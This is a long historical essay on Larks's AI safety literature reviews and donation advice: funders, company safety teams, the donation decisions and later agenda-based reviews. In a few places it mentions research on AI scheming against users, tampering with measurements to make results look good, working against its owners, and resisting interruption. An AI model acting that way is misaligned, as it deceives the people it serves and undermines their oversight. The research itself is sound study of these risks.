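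Much of the money still goes to organizations. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants worth $2.0 million in the cycle from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Four organizations, Forethought, Lyptus Research, Lightcone Infrastructure and Apart Research, received $765,000, or 38% of the total. One regrantor, Marius Hobbhahn, gave Lightcone $25,000 but noted that he had meant his budget for individuals studying whether AI systems scheme against their users. Among the grants to individuals, one of $32,000 supported someone for three months while they moved into AI safety work, and several of less than $1,000 covered travel to conferences.

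The total funding for individuals across the field is hard to estimate, because the table of funders in Manifund's bulletin does not separate them from organizations. The LTFF and Manifund together gave about $7.2 million in 2025. Even if all of it had gone to individuals, it would have been less than 2% of the $409 million from Coefficient Giving, which also funded some individuals.

In September 2026, Coefficient's programme for people changing careers moved to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that had begun making grants that year. BlueDot expected to give about $11 million in 2026, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes its grants as aimed at new projects and individuals. Some of this money helps people enter the field, which is closer to the training grants Larks doubted than to the individual research Larks most wanted to fund.

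## Safety research inside OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic

Larks eventually gave the safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and later Anthropic their own entries, although these teams hardly needed donations. Independent researchers often did need money, but donors had no easy way to give it to them.

### From three sentences to full entries

Larks wrote only three sentences about OpenAI in 2016, which mentioned its huge pledges, doubted that it was the best place for further donations, and expressed hope of writing a longer section the next year. DeepMind had no entry, although Larks's list of the year's best papers included one with a DeepMind researcher as first author.

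Larks was short of time in 2017 and left out the longer section, instead covering both organizations under related work by other parties. That included "possibly my favourite paper of the year", *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In it, Paul Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and asked which was closer to what they wanted. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the system then trained to score well with that model. This let people teach the system things they could recognize but not write down as a formula. Larks said the method worked much better than expected.

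Larks first gave OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain full entries in 2018, in the same format as the charities' entries. The entries discussed eight works from DeepMind, five from OpenAI and three from Google Brain.

The DeepMind paper *AI Safety Gridworlds* introduced a set of small environments that test for unsafe behaviour, such as resisting interruption or causing damage on the way to a goal. Larks hoped that a machine learning paper without a section on these tests would one day look odd. But Larks found that only one of the papers citing *AI Safety Gridworlds* over the next year had used the tests.

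By 2021 Google Brain's entry had gone and Anthropic had one. Anthropic's was very short, because its first paper had missed the cutoff.

### Job advice instead of a donation link

The finance sections of the companies' entries listed no runway or donation link. Larks wrote that individual donations to OpenAI would struggle to make a noticeable difference, because it was well funded and its safety team was part of a larger organization. For DeepMind, Larks simply noted that Google owned it. Larks suggested that each of the two "could be an excellent place to apply to work", in wording that hardly changed between 2018 and 2021, and described Anthropic as "a good place to work".

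The safety team's position within the company matters because a company that receives $10,000 from a donor for safety research can spend $10,000 less of its own money on it. If it does, the donor has in effect paid for something else.

Larks gave similar advice about some organizations that were not companies. In 2018 Larks gave the Australian National University its own entry and warned that donations would probably do little to support its safety researchers. Larks also suggested applying to work at Open Philanthropy, which already had plenty of money.

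Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and in return Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He left in 2021, when the grant expired. A donor giving $5,000 could not expect a similar arrangement.

The job advice fits Larks's view of how AI might become safe. Larks hoped that a growing share of AI researchers would care about safety and that companies would adopt safer methods because their workers, managers and specialist investors wanted them to. In 2020 Larks covered a study in which Haydn Belfield of CSER concluded that AI workers would probably keep significant power to change their employers through activism. Larks agreed, but pointed out that the workers would first have to care about the right things.

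Convergence, a small research group, advised the investment firm Lionheart Ventures in 2021 on how to invest ethically in companies developing advanced AI, and evaluated four such companies.

One reader of the 2021 edition wanted recommendations of employers as well as charities. Larks's paragraphs on papers would help a job applicant see what a team worked on, but it is hard to learn from papers who would manage the applicant, what they could publish and how much of their time would go into making models more powerful. Larks pointed job seekers to the 128 positions then listed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and thought all of them worth filling with sensible people.

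### Why the budget comparison fails

Larks's comparison of research with spending doesn't work for a company, because most of its budget pays for building and selling AI.

Suppose a company spends $500 million a year, including $10 million on a safety team that publishes ten papers. The cost per paper is $50 million based on the company's whole budget, or $1 million based on the team's. The first figure is absurdly high, but the second is too low because the team also uses models and computers that the rest of the company paid for.

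For the 2020 paper *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, OpenAI researchers started with large language models the company had already built. They hired contractors by the hour to judge the summaries, instead of the cheaper online workers researchers often use. A charity repeating the work would have needed both the models and the money for better judges.

Larks gave no estimate of what OpenAI or DeepMind spent on safety. This did little harm to donors choosing between charities, since neither company was an option, but it kept them from comparing how much the charities and the companies achieved per dollar. For example, MIRI spent about $7.5 million in 2021, and donors could not tell from the review whether DeepMind's safety team would have achieved more with the same amount.

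The companies also did not publish all their work. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less in future, and by 2021 Larks described it as "significantly more selective about disclosure". This mattered less to donors than MIRI's secrecy did, because OpenAI was not asking them for money.

### Safety papers next to capability papers

Larks discussed three papers from OpenAI and three from DeepMind in 2021. One of each three was mainly about making AI more capable.

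OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* introduced Codex, the model behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The researchers trained a language model on public code, asked it to write short programs from descriptions in English, and tested whether the programs worked. They found that a prompt containing bad code made the model more likely to write bad code, even when it could do better. Larks thought there might be a good safety lesson in this, but that the paper as a whole was more about increasing capabilities.

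Larks called the title of the DeepMind paper, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, worrying. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero could learn chess or Go, but learning one did not help it with the other. For the new paper, DeepMind built XLand, a three-dimensional world that could produce a huge variety of games, and kept giving its agents tasks that were hard but not impossible. It wanted them to learn skills that would carry over to new games.

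Larks had criticisms of DeepMind's other two papers, one on filtering rude or offensive text and the other on applying a theory of justice to AI. In the entry, Larks called DeepMind's safety team "very sophisticated", but most of the evidence for this was elsewhere in the review. For example, DeepMind researchers helped write a paper in FHI's entry that Larks rated excellent. It described a system that learns by imitating a teacher and asks for help when its most plausible models of the teacher make different predictions. Under certain assumptions, this keeps the probability of a catastrophe low.

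The same problem arose in 2020, when two of OpenAI's six works were about the benefits of making models larger. One of them introduced the language model GPT-3 and included a detailed section on how people might misuse it.

Capability papers make it harder to judge a company's output. If they bring unsafe AI closer, as Larks feared, a company that published five safety papers and five capability papers might have done less good than one that published only five safety papers. Larks tagged the Codex and XLand papers "Capabilities", but did not try to weigh them against the companies' safety work.

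Some papers are both alignment research and product development. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" describes training a model to write summaries that people approved of, rather than ones that looked like human writing. It also tests how far the model can be pushed towards a high predicted approval score before the summaries get worse. Both parts are useful for alignment because a powerful system might also find ways to score well without doing what people want. But better summaries also make a better product, and donors may disagree about how much to discount the paper for that.

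### When the authors leave

In December 2020 most of OpenAI's safety team left. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and several others founded Anthropic, and Christiano founded ARC. The departures were supposedly unrelated to each other or to any problems at OpenAI, but Larks did not find the stated reasons entirely convincing and questioned why they couldn't have done the same safety work at OpenAI. OpenAI also seemed to have no replacements ready, though Jan Leike, who had left DeepMind that June, later joined.

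All three papers in OpenAI's 2021 entry had at least one author who had since left the company: Christiano for the paper on debate, Olah for the one on how a network detects curves, and Amodei for Codex. Larks rated only the curves paper excellent. It explains the network's method in plain English and describes more or less rebuilding the network from that explanation. Larks wondered whether this would be as easy with a language model.

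Olah's new colleagues at Anthropic were already working on that question. One of the researchers replied under the review that they had published their first attempt the day before. They could not yet fully explain individual neurons, but they had worked out the function of some attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Anyone following this research therefore had to read OpenAI's work for the first half and Anthropic's for the second, although some of the same people worked on both.

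Researchers were also leaving organizations that donors could support for companies, where donors could no longer fund their work. Besides Shah, DeepMind hired Tom Everitt from the Australian National University in 2018 and later Allan Dafoe, the founder of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Larks had first praised Leike for a paper from his time at the Australian National University, then for the gridworlds at DeepMind. By 2021 Leike was at OpenAI.

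### How much of the best work was in companies

Larks concluded in 2021 that "an increasingly large amount of the best work" was happening inside DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Larks considered this good news overall, but wrote that "we can't really do much here". Many of the charities were well funded too, so donors had fewer attractive options than the amount of good research might suggest.

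Larks's own ratings show little shift. If OpenAI is counted as a company throughout, two of the five papers Larks considered most valuable in 2016 had an author at a company, as did three of the seven Larks called excellent in 2018 and two of the five in 2021. Larks gave eight DeepMind works their own paragraph in 2018, six in 2019, four in 2020 and three in 2021.

These numbers are too small to prove Larks wrong, and they partly reflect what Larks chose to read. Larks preferred work that might affect a donation, which would have made company research a lower priority.

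The table below shows how many works had their own paragraph in each organization's 2021 entry. It excludes the section for other research.

| Type of organization | Entries with at least one work | Works | Share of works |
|---|---|---|---|
| University institutes | 6 | 43 | 48% |
| Non-profits | 11 | 41 | 46% |
| Companies | 2 | 6 | 7% |

The companies' share rises to 16% if it includes the eight works in other entries that had a co-author at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. These shares don't measure importance. For example, fourteen of the university works came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank at Georgetown University, and many of those were short introductions or translations for policymakers.

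The division has changed since then. Governments had no entries in 2021 and only began setting up AI safety institutes in 2023. FHI, which produced seven of the university works, closed in 2024.

### What donors can learn from company research

The main reason for a donor to read about the companies is to find out which research does not need charitable funding. If OpenAI and DeepMind are both paying people to work on learning from human feedback, a charity that wants to do the same research has to explain what it would add.

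Andrew Critch and David Krueger applied this reasoning to whole areas of research in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They argued that companies would have a strong commercial reason to make a single AI system do what its user wants, because customers will not pay for one that doesn't. They saw less reason for companies to solve problems that arise when many systems and people with different goals affect each other, which made work on those problems more likely to need outside support.

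This argument has limits. A company may stop its safety research once a product is safe enough to sell, or not publish its results. It may also lose the people doing the work, as OpenAI did within a few weeks. A donor who decides that a company is handling a problem well needs to check again the next year, and a yearly review makes that easier.

Reviews that cover companies and charities together also show what outsiders do that companies are unlikely to do themselves. In 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar could beat strong human players at the video game StarCraft II. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, which spent about $316,000 that year, examined the matches and argued that much of AlphaStar's success came from unfair advantages, such as faster clicking and a better view of the map. Korzekwa persuaded Larks that people had not yet lost on equal terms. The fairness of the matches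 matters to anyone using such results to judge how soon advanced AI will arrive.

Another example is the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to building human-level AI first. Larks called this "very sensible" in 2018. Three years later, Belfield and Shin-Shin Hua argued in a paper for CSER that keeping the promise might break European competition law, especially if the two companies were market leaders and the race was nearly over. They were fairly optimistic about finding a solution. Larks was less optimistic but rated the paper excellent. OpenAI had little reason to publicize a legal flaw in its own promise, whereas CSER could investigate it with money from grants and donations.

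## From entries to donations

After reading the entries, a donor knew what each organization had published, roughly what it spent and how long its money would last. Larks had no formula for turning this information into a donation. From 2017, the reviews ended with much the same sentence, in which Larks described subjectively weighing each organization's productivity against the resources it had used and donating accordingly.

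### Hiding the answer

Larks wrote the decision itself in rot13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so "MIRI" becomes "ZVEV". The alphabet has 26 letters, so applying the code twice restores the original. Internet users have long hidden film endings this way. Larks wanted readers to decide where to give before they saw someone else's answer. In the first three editions Larks presented this as an option, and from 2019 Larks strongly recommended it.

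The code may have concealed less than Larks hoped, because the text in plain English hinted at the donations. The 2017 conclusion called MIRI basically irreplaceable and GCRI remarkably productive for its size. The coded line below it announced that the two main gifts would go to these organizations.

One reader of the 2021 edition suggested that Larks rank the organizations, or at least say which ones were good enough to fund. The reader proposed building the ranking by comparing two organizations at a time. For the 23 research organizations in the review, this would take at most about 84 comparisons rather than all 253 possible pairs, because many of the answers follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, there is no need to compare A with C.

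A ranking would have made it easier to see whether Larks's opinions were consistent. But a ranking by research quality would have put several organizations that didn't need donations near the top, and a ranking by the value of the next dollar would have required the judgement Larks found hardest.

### The six decisions

The table shows the decoded choices. They are plans made in December, and Larks never gave amounts.

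| Edition | Planned recipients | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI, FHI, GCRI | Somewhat more to MIRI than to FHI, and less to GCRI |
| 2017 | MIRI, GCRI, AI Impacts | Much less to AI Impacts |
| 2018 | CHAI, GCRI | Also planned to pay individual researchers for finished work |
| 2019 | CHAI, GCRI, Ought, LTFF | Wanted to see more from GCRI the next year |
| 2020 | CHAI, BERI, LTFF | A "significant" gift to CHAI; BERI only probable |
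| 2021 | LTFF | BERI probably the second choice |

GCRI, the smallest research charity on the list in most years, appears four times. CHAI and the LTFF each appear three times.

A reader of the first edition asked why Larks was splitting the money. If one charity does more good with the next dollar than any other, a small donor should normally give it everything, because $10,000 is too little to change which charity is best. The reader suggested that Larks might be unsure which charity was best and want to avoid the feeling of having missed it, or might expect to influence so many other people that their combined gifts would use up the best opportunity.

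The second reason would have applied to GCRI if the review had been very influential. If 200 readers had each sent GCRI $5,000, it would have received $1 million, almost six times what it spent in 2016. Larks may not have had nearly that much influence.

### Why the recipients changed

In 2016 and 2017 Larks was willing to bet on MIRI because nobody else seemed likely to do its work. The 2017 review called the bet a long shot that depended on MIRI's view of how AI would develop. The field of candidates for donations was also unusually small that year, since FHI had asked to be left out and CHAI was not looking for money.

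Larks ended donations to MIRI in 2018, after it stopped publishing most of its results. Larks had donated for many years but wrote, "I cannot in good faith do so this year". MIRI also had large reserves and a bigger budget than any other organization in the review, except perhaps FHI. Larks made the same decision in 2019. In 2020, Larks still thought MIRI had good people and that the work it did publish was strong, but would not endorse funding a large organization for years without tangible evidence.

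CHAI took MIRI's place. Larks had reviewed it in detail for the first time in 2018 and was impressed by how much good research it produced. FHI's work was also very good, but Larks thought CHAI could make better use of more money. One reason was that FHI, like the Global Priorities Institute, had to fund each researcher's contract in advance, which raised the effective cost of supporting research there. Larks admitted that hiring in the San Francisco Bay Area was not cheap either.

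The clearest comparison of output with budget was between GCRI and CSER, which both covered a range of catastrophic risks and mostly wrote about strategy. In 2018 Larks was not sure that GCRI had produced less than CSER in total, even though GCRI had spent far less. On that basis Larks gave to GCRI and not to CSER, without having to estimate the value of a paper.

Comparisons between less similar organizations depended more on their plans. AI Impacts resembled GCRI, but it planned to hire new people, while GCRI planned to give its part-time staff more hours. Larks considered GCRI's plan much less risky, and AI Impacts already had enough money to try its own. Ought was a close call. Larks decided against it in 2018 but in favor of it in 2019, because it was one of the few places where a donor could pay directly for technical research.

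Some of these choices did not fit the entries well. In 2019 Larks gave to CHAI even though it had plenty of cash and much of its work concerned present-day AI. Larks also gave to GCRI again in a year when its output had fallen, in case the fall was only a matter of timing. By 2020 Larks had dropped GCRI from the decision without explanation.

### From organizations to a fund

In 2018, Larks thought the Future of Life Institute's latest grants were better than its earlier ones but declined to donate, explaining, "I prefer to directly evaluate where to donate". A year later, Larks gave to the LTFF for the first time and called this a major change.

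Larks's reason was that many of the best large organizations no longer needed small donors, while the LTFF could fund small projects that these donors could not fund themselves. In 2020 Larks knew of no other practical way for small donors to support such projects.

The 2018 plan to pay individual researchers was an earlier attempt to solve the same problem. Larks disliked a system in which people either had a research job or did not, and in which funders paid in advance for work that might never appear. Under the plan, Larks would have sent money to people who had already done something useful, with no application and no conditions. This applied the reviews' emphasis on past results to individuals. It would have worked best for researchers who had enough to live on until the money came. Larks did not mention any such gifts in the later decisions, and in 2019 complained of having few practical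 ways to support doctoral students.

Donors who didn't want to choose between organizations and individuals could also give to BERI, which helped university groups and so let them support CHAI, FHI and CSER together. In 2020 Larks thought this might keep academics focused on catastrophic risks better than a direct grant would. The main worry was that BERI was close to a one-man operation and that Larks knew little about its new head, Sawyer Bernath. Assessing Bernath therefore mattered as much as assessing an independent researcher would.

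By 2021 most of the organizations whose research Larks admired were companies, had enough money for their plans, or disclosed too little to evaluate. The long survey of papers had mostly ruled out organizations to donate to. The LTFF remained an option. Larks highly valued its support for individual researchers and wanted it to have more money than it needed, so that skilled people could count on making a career out of its grants.

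This choice was harder to justify to readers than the earlier ones. Larks acknowledged that the LTFF's public disclosure had been weak but found its private disclosures adequate. Larks had stopped supporting MIRI because outsiders could not see what it was doing. Readers relying on public documents could not see most of the LTFF's 2021 grants either, and had to trust that Larks had seen enough. The difference is that Larks had read drafts about the fund's grants but had seen little, if any, of MIRI's secret research.

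### What the organizations would have funded

In 2021 Larks asked each organization contacted for the review which other organization it would be most excited to see funded. The most common answer by far was the LTFF. The second most common was some version of "fund something that seems underfunded".

Researchers know things about one another that an outside donor does not, such as who is good to work with and which projects are stuck, and asking them is an easy way to find out. Larks considered the organizations' answers a significant point in favor of the LTFF, but did not publish how many had replied or how many had named it. Some declined to name anyone, and Larks regretted not promising them to publish only combined results.

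Larks identified several possible biases in the answers. Respondents might favor well-known organizations at the center of their social circles, and organizations friendly with Larks were probably more willing to answer. Some respondents might have hoped for a grant from the LTFF, though each could expect only a small share of any extra money the fund received. Larks thought most answers were honest.

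The fund's managers also had ties to the organizations in the review. Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI, Oliver Habryka ran Lightcone, and Adam Gleave was a doctoral student at CHAI. Their colleagues were well placed to know how well they chose grants, but also had good reason to judge them kindly. Even without such ties, the LTFF is a convenient answer because it leaves someone else to judge the work of rival research groups. The vague answer in second place was convenient for the same reason.

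A public endorsement is easier to assess because readers can see who is making it and why. In comments on the 2016 and 2017 editions, Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER urged donors to support GCRI, which competed with CSER for some of the same money. He wrote that GCRI's staff had been generous with their expertise, that it had trouble attracting large funders, and that it had never had enough money to show what it could do. Readers who thought he was being loyal to friends could discount his opinion.

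### Conflicts of interest

At first Larks listed personal connections in some detail. In 2016 these included an internship at MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute), brief volunteering for Giving What We Can, and an unsuccessful or abandoned job application to FHI. Later editions added that Larks had no financial ties to the organizations beyond donating, and had never had a romantic relationship with anyone who had worked at them.

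The 2018 edition named ten organizations where Larks had friends and eight where Larks did not really have any. Larks suggested that readers worried about bias give more weight to the second group, while bearing in mind that Larks knew less about it. Of the eight recipients over the six years, six are in the first group and only GCRI is in the second. The other is the LTFF, and Larks knew two of its managers reasonably well.

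This is only weak evidence of favoritism, because the organizations where Larks had friends included most of the strongest candidates. The four gifts to GCRI also suggest that Larks would donate to an organization without having a friend on its staff. Readers at least had enough information to consider the question.

In 2019 Larks declined to evaluate Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaker mostly financed by Jaan Tallinn, because of conflicts of interest. In 2020 Larks disclosed that a spouse had done contract work for Open Philanthropy. By 2021 Larks had many more conflicts and could not disclose all of them individually because of "another ethical constraint", which Larks did not explain. Larks told readers to assume a conflict with every organization.

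A reader objected that if everything counts as a conflict, nothing does, and proposed sorting the organizations by whether Larks had no conflict, a mild one, or a moderate or strong one, to help donors without revealing details. Larks agreed that this would be much more useful and had written something like it in an earlier draft, but could not reveal even that a conflict existed with a particular organization.

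Larks may well have had no better option, short of leaving organizations out or not publishing. But readers learned less about Larks's ties in 2021 than they had about Open Philanthropy's from the disclosures Larks criticized in 2016. The coded decision that year included a warning not to treat it as a recommendation, which only people who decoded it would see.

### Whether the reviews moved money

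According to one commenter, by December 2017 the first edition was tied for the most upvoted post ever on the Effective Altruism Forum. Giving Compass, a website that collects articles for donors of all kinds, published an excerpt from the conclusion of Larks's 2017 review. The excerpt includes the praise for MIRI and GCRI but stops just before the coded decision about where to donate, so readers had to visit the forum to find it.

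There is little evidence that the reviews changed how anyone gave. A reader of the 2020 edition wrote that it had "updated me further towards donating to the LTFF this year". Another had used it to evaluate charities quickly when a donation-matching offer began. In the comments on the *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, someone deciding where to give called it "enormously helpful". None of them mentioned an amount, and only the first named a recipient.

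Agreement with Larks doesn't prove influence, either. One reader strongly agreed with the 2017 edition and had given to two of the organizations Larks chose, GCRI the year before and MIRI that year. But the reader said the gift to MIRI came from a good experience of working there.

Donor lotteries would be a good place to look for stronger evidence. People pool their money and one winner decides where all of it goes, which gives the winner a good reason to read a long review. Winners also often explain their decisions publicly. If one said that Larks's reviews had influenced a particular grant, that would connect the reviews to a known sum, but the readers' comments contain no such case. From 2019 Larks asked donors to report whether the review had affected their donations, but did not publish a tally.

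It is also hard to tell from MIRI's fundraising whether the review affected donations. MIRI missed its 2019 target by about $400,000, in the second year that Larks declined to give because of its secrecy. But other donors who had heard about the secrecy might have stopped giving for the same reason without reading the review.

There is better evidence that the reviews encouraged organizations to explain their work. After the 2020 edition, someone from AI Impacts commented that it now had a page listing its work for the year, which would be more complete than Larks's list. Researchers also used the reviews to keep up with the field. In *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Flint was impressed by how much of the year's work Larks had covered. These are real benefits, but they do not show that donations went to better organizations.

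### Small donors beside Open Philanthropy

Even a very influential review would have affected only a small part of the field's funding. Larks estimated that Open Philanthropy granted about $68.5 million for work on AI in 2021, out of $324 million for all its causes. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $47 million of the AI money and CHAI received $12 million, together 86% of it. A donor with $5,000 could add less than 0.01% to the AI total.

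The grant to CHAI equaled nearly seven years of its planned spending. A year earlier, Larks had picked CHAI as the best technical research group that could still credibly use more money. An outside donor could carefully compare papers and budgets and still not know that such a large grant was coming.

Small donors also had limited control over how their money was used. BERI let them reserve a gift for one university group, but Larks guessed that this would make almost no difference, because BERI could move its other money to compensate.

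Larger funders were already supporting the LTFF. SFF gave it $2.1 million in 2021, equal to more than two-fifths of what the LTFF granted that year. This fits the organizations' high opinion of the fund, but weakens the argument that the fund depended on small donors.

Small donors may have been more useful as critics. Larks credited another forum user with observing that almost everyone able to evaluate Open Philanthropy had received its money or might want it. Larks had the same conflict of interest, but still checked the results of Open Philanthropy's fellowships for doctoral students in AI. More than half of the students chosen in 2018 and 2019 seemed to have no publications relevant to AI safety from 2019 to 2021, and only two had co-written a paper that Larks considered highly relevant. Open Philanthropy replied that the programme was partly meant to build a community, but Larks saw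 little evidence that the students were working together.

### What became of the recipients

Larks's decision to stop funding MIRI looks good in hindsight. In December 2020, MIRI announced that its secret research programme had made disappointing progress and would no longer be its main focus. Larks had not predicted this. Larks withheld money because outsiders could not tell whether the research was going well, and that rule protected donors from a failure they could not see.

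The 2017 gift looks worse, and there were some warnings at the time. MIRI was nearly doubling its budget to pay for engineers whose work donors could not yet judge, and Larks had already noticed that MIRI's research was becoming harder for outsiders to follow. In 2024 MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication, a change no one could have predicted from its 2016 papers. Anyone who supported MIRI for its mathematics and shared Larks's doubts about public campaigns would now have little reason to donate.

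FHI's closure in April 2024 had little to do with its research. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Larks had suggested in 2016 that belonging to a university might protect a charity's money from theft and mismanagement, but noted that Imperial College, the parent of another charity, had misplaced $333,000. Nobody could reasonably have predicted in 2016 that Oxford would stop FHI from hiring and fundraising. By 2021 the fundraising ban was a clear warning, and the Centre for the Governance of AI had just left, partly to be more independent of Oxford. The only possible drawback of leaving that Larks mentioned was a loss of prestige.

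Larks's 2016 gift to FHI paid for research over the next year or so, and FHI went on to produce several papers that Larks rated excellent, so FHI's later closure does not mean the gift was wasted.

GCRI stayed small. Giving its part-time staff more hours turned out to be less safe than Larks had expected, at least in the first year, but Seth Baum was still publishing research on AI there in 2024. AI Impacts received only one small gift, in 2017, when its annual budget was about $60,000. It had just published a widely discussed survey of when AI researchers expected machines to outperform people. Larks had noticed how much the survey achieved, but gave much more to MIRI. In January 2024, AI Impacts released a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers.

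Ought, which Larks chose for a donation in 2019, moved its AI research assistant Elicit into a separate company in 2023. Donors had helped pay for the early experiments, but the later work became a commercial product.

The LTFF fulfilled Larks's hopes for a while, but it announced its closure in 2026, partly because its managers wanted to do other things. Larks had noted in 2021 that turnover among managers was high and would probably remain so. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 was much harder to foresee. Larks had expected FTX's new foundation to make large, thoughtful grants, and a review of research papers could not have revealed that the money for those grants came from fraud.

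## How later reviews separated mapping the research from advising donors

In the 2021 edition, Larks seemed to expect to write another. Larks advertised for an assistant for the next year, and mentioned that the Centre for Effective Altruism had once briefly shown interest in the idea and that someone might pay for it. Larks also apologized for cutting corners because of a day job, other projects, "the miracle of life" and computer games. No later edition appeared, and Larks does not seem to have explained why.

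A successor would have had far more papers to read. One count, which used a language model to classify papers by title and abstract, found 31 safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences in 2021 and 744 in 2025. In 2026, only about 16% of the safety papers checked had a confirmed link to a known safety organization or funder, though the check used a fixed list of organizations and probably missed some links. A review with one entry per safety organization would still have had no obvious place for most of this research.

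Larks both surveyed the year's papers and advised donors where to give, but later writers mostly either mapped the research or advised donors, not both.

### Judging plans instead of papers

Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's overview, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), took about 75 hours to write. Larsen, then in a training programme for alignment researchers, wrote about 85% of it. Larsen and Lifland named Larks's reviews among the earlier overviews.

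Their summary table still consists mostly of organizations, which take up 15 of its 24 rows. Four rows are for academics with their own research groups, and five are for projects such as Team Shard, a handful of people studying how training gives a system its values. Each row gives the problem, the approach, and usually the number of people and the starting date. The table includes staff estimates for companies, which Larks had not provided. OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers and 100 people working on capabilities, and DeepMind had 20 to 25 people on its alignment teams out of more than 1,000 employees.

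Larks had mainly asked what each paper added, while Larsen and Lifland asked whether an organization's whole plan could work. This difference shows in their opinion of CHAI. Stuart Russell, CHAI's founder, wanted to build machines that treat their work as a cooperative game with a person. Both players try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is, so the machine has a reason to defer to the person.

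Larsen thought the hard part was getting a deep learning system to try to maximize the person's reward at all. He was about 95% confident that deep learning would lead to human-level AI, and Lifland was more than 80% confident. If they were right, Russell's plan left out the main difficulty. A donor who expected some other kind of AI could reasonably disagree. Larks had chosen CHAI for a donation three times, largely because it produced so much good research. A donor could accept that judgement and still doubt Russell's plan.

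Larsen and Larks also differed about publishing. Larsen wanted Anthropic to publish less of its interpretability research because it might help people build more powerful AI. Larks worried about this too, but an organization that publishes less gets little credit in a review based on public papers.

Larsen and Lifland gave no budgets, reserves or donation links. They found ARC's work promising, for example, but a reader could not tell whether ARC needed money.

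### Agendas as the unit

In November 2023 Gavin Leech, who posts as technicalities, and Stag published the first "shallow review", which sorted research by agenda. They wrote that, unlike "the late Larks reviews", theirs did not mainly aim to direct donations. Readers who wanted to donate could use Manifund, the LTFF or another body with specialist grantmakers. Leech disclosed that he had applied for an LTFF grant to support the review.

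Leech argued for mapping the field on the grounds that nobody can improve how it divides its resources without knowing how it divides them now. People had trouble finding out which projects others had abandoned or renamed. The active agendas had changed completely in the five years since Leech had entered the field.

The 2023 review lists about 55 agendas or groups. Most fall under four headings: understanding existing models, controlling them, using AI to solve the problem, and theory. A fifth heading covers organizations with several lines of work, such as DeepMind, Anthropic and Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception. A typical listing has:

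- a one-sentence summary
- a "theory of change", meaning the steps by which the work is supposed to make AI safer
- some of the people involved and an estimate of full-time staff
- the year's outputs and any published criticism
- funders and approximate resources

Most listings also name five qualities that Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted in an AI project, including trustworthy leadership and good security, with a question mark after them. Leech did not score anyone on these qualities but included them to remind readers how little people in the field know about each other.

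Larks's coverage of Paul Christiano's work on human oversight was scattered over seven entries. Sorting by agenda solves much of this problem. The 2025 edition lists six outputs on debate together, so a donor who wants to support this research can follow its progress without reading about OpenAI.

The staff estimates also give donors a rough idea of how crowded an agenda is. In 2023 Leech and Stag estimated that about 80 people were trying to work out in detail how neural networks compute their answers, and about two were trying to make AI settle for a good enough result. Leech thought, with low confidence, that the first field probably had enough people. But an agenda may have few people because others found it unpromising.

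The estimates are too rough to show growth. For the ordinary work of training models to behave as people want, they were about 1,000 people in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024 and more than 500 in 2025. The last figure is a lower bound, so the number may not have fallen. The review estimated that the field as a whole was growing by about 20% a year.

An agenda is also harder to define than an organization. *Methodology* (2025), which explains how the team made the latest edition, says that people working on an agenda may share methods, aims or simply leaders and collaborators. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* calls the agenda "an odd unit", partly because it leaves out exploratory research that has no manifesto. A review organized by agenda therefore omits researchers who are still looking for the right problem, even though they may deserve grants.

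### The trouble with putting a price on an agenda

The 2023 listings often gave an organization's whole budget under one of its agendas. CHAI's $12.2 million for 2021 appeared under reward learning, although CHAI did a good deal of other research. Redwood's $5.3 million appeared twice, under methods for using AI that might be working against its owners and under work on AI that tampers with measurements to make its results look good.

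Adding up these listings would count Redwood's money twice and would not show what either project cost. Larks made a similar mistake in 2016 by crediting the same policy papers to two organizations.

Leech and four co-authors hoped the 2024 edition would help funders see what others had funded and how much they had given, but admitted that "this proves to be hard". They recorded publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024, which worked best for small groups with one main agenda. For example, Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside a network during training, had received $700,050 from three named funders. They listed $4 billion for Anthropic, noting that the share for safety was unknown, and only "Millions" for interpretability in general.

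The 2025 edition kept the names of many funders but dropped the amounts, so readers cannot use it to repeat Larks's comparison of output with spending, even roughly.

The table shows what changed across the three editions. The 2023 agenda total is a count of the listings, and the link totals are the authors' estimates.

| Edition | Agendas | Links | Information about money | Where the companies appear |
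|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | about 55 | about 200 | Funders and approximate resources | With other groups that have several agendas |
| December 2024 | – | about 300 | Funders and publicly announced amounts | Under "Miscellaneous" |
| December 2025 | about 70 | about 800 | Funders only | In their own section, "Labs" |

The links include blog posts as well as papers. Some of the increase came from more thorough searching, so it does not measure how fast the field grew.

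The 2024 edition added three other details to each listing: the standard alignment problems the work might solve, the kind of method it used, and how difficult alignment would have to be for the work to matter. Donors can use the difficulty rating without funding figures. A donor who expects present methods to fail badly can look for agendas marked "worst-case", such as ARC's attempt to predict when a model will behave unexpectedly, while one who expects those methods to work fairly well may prefer research on improving them.

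### The 2025 map

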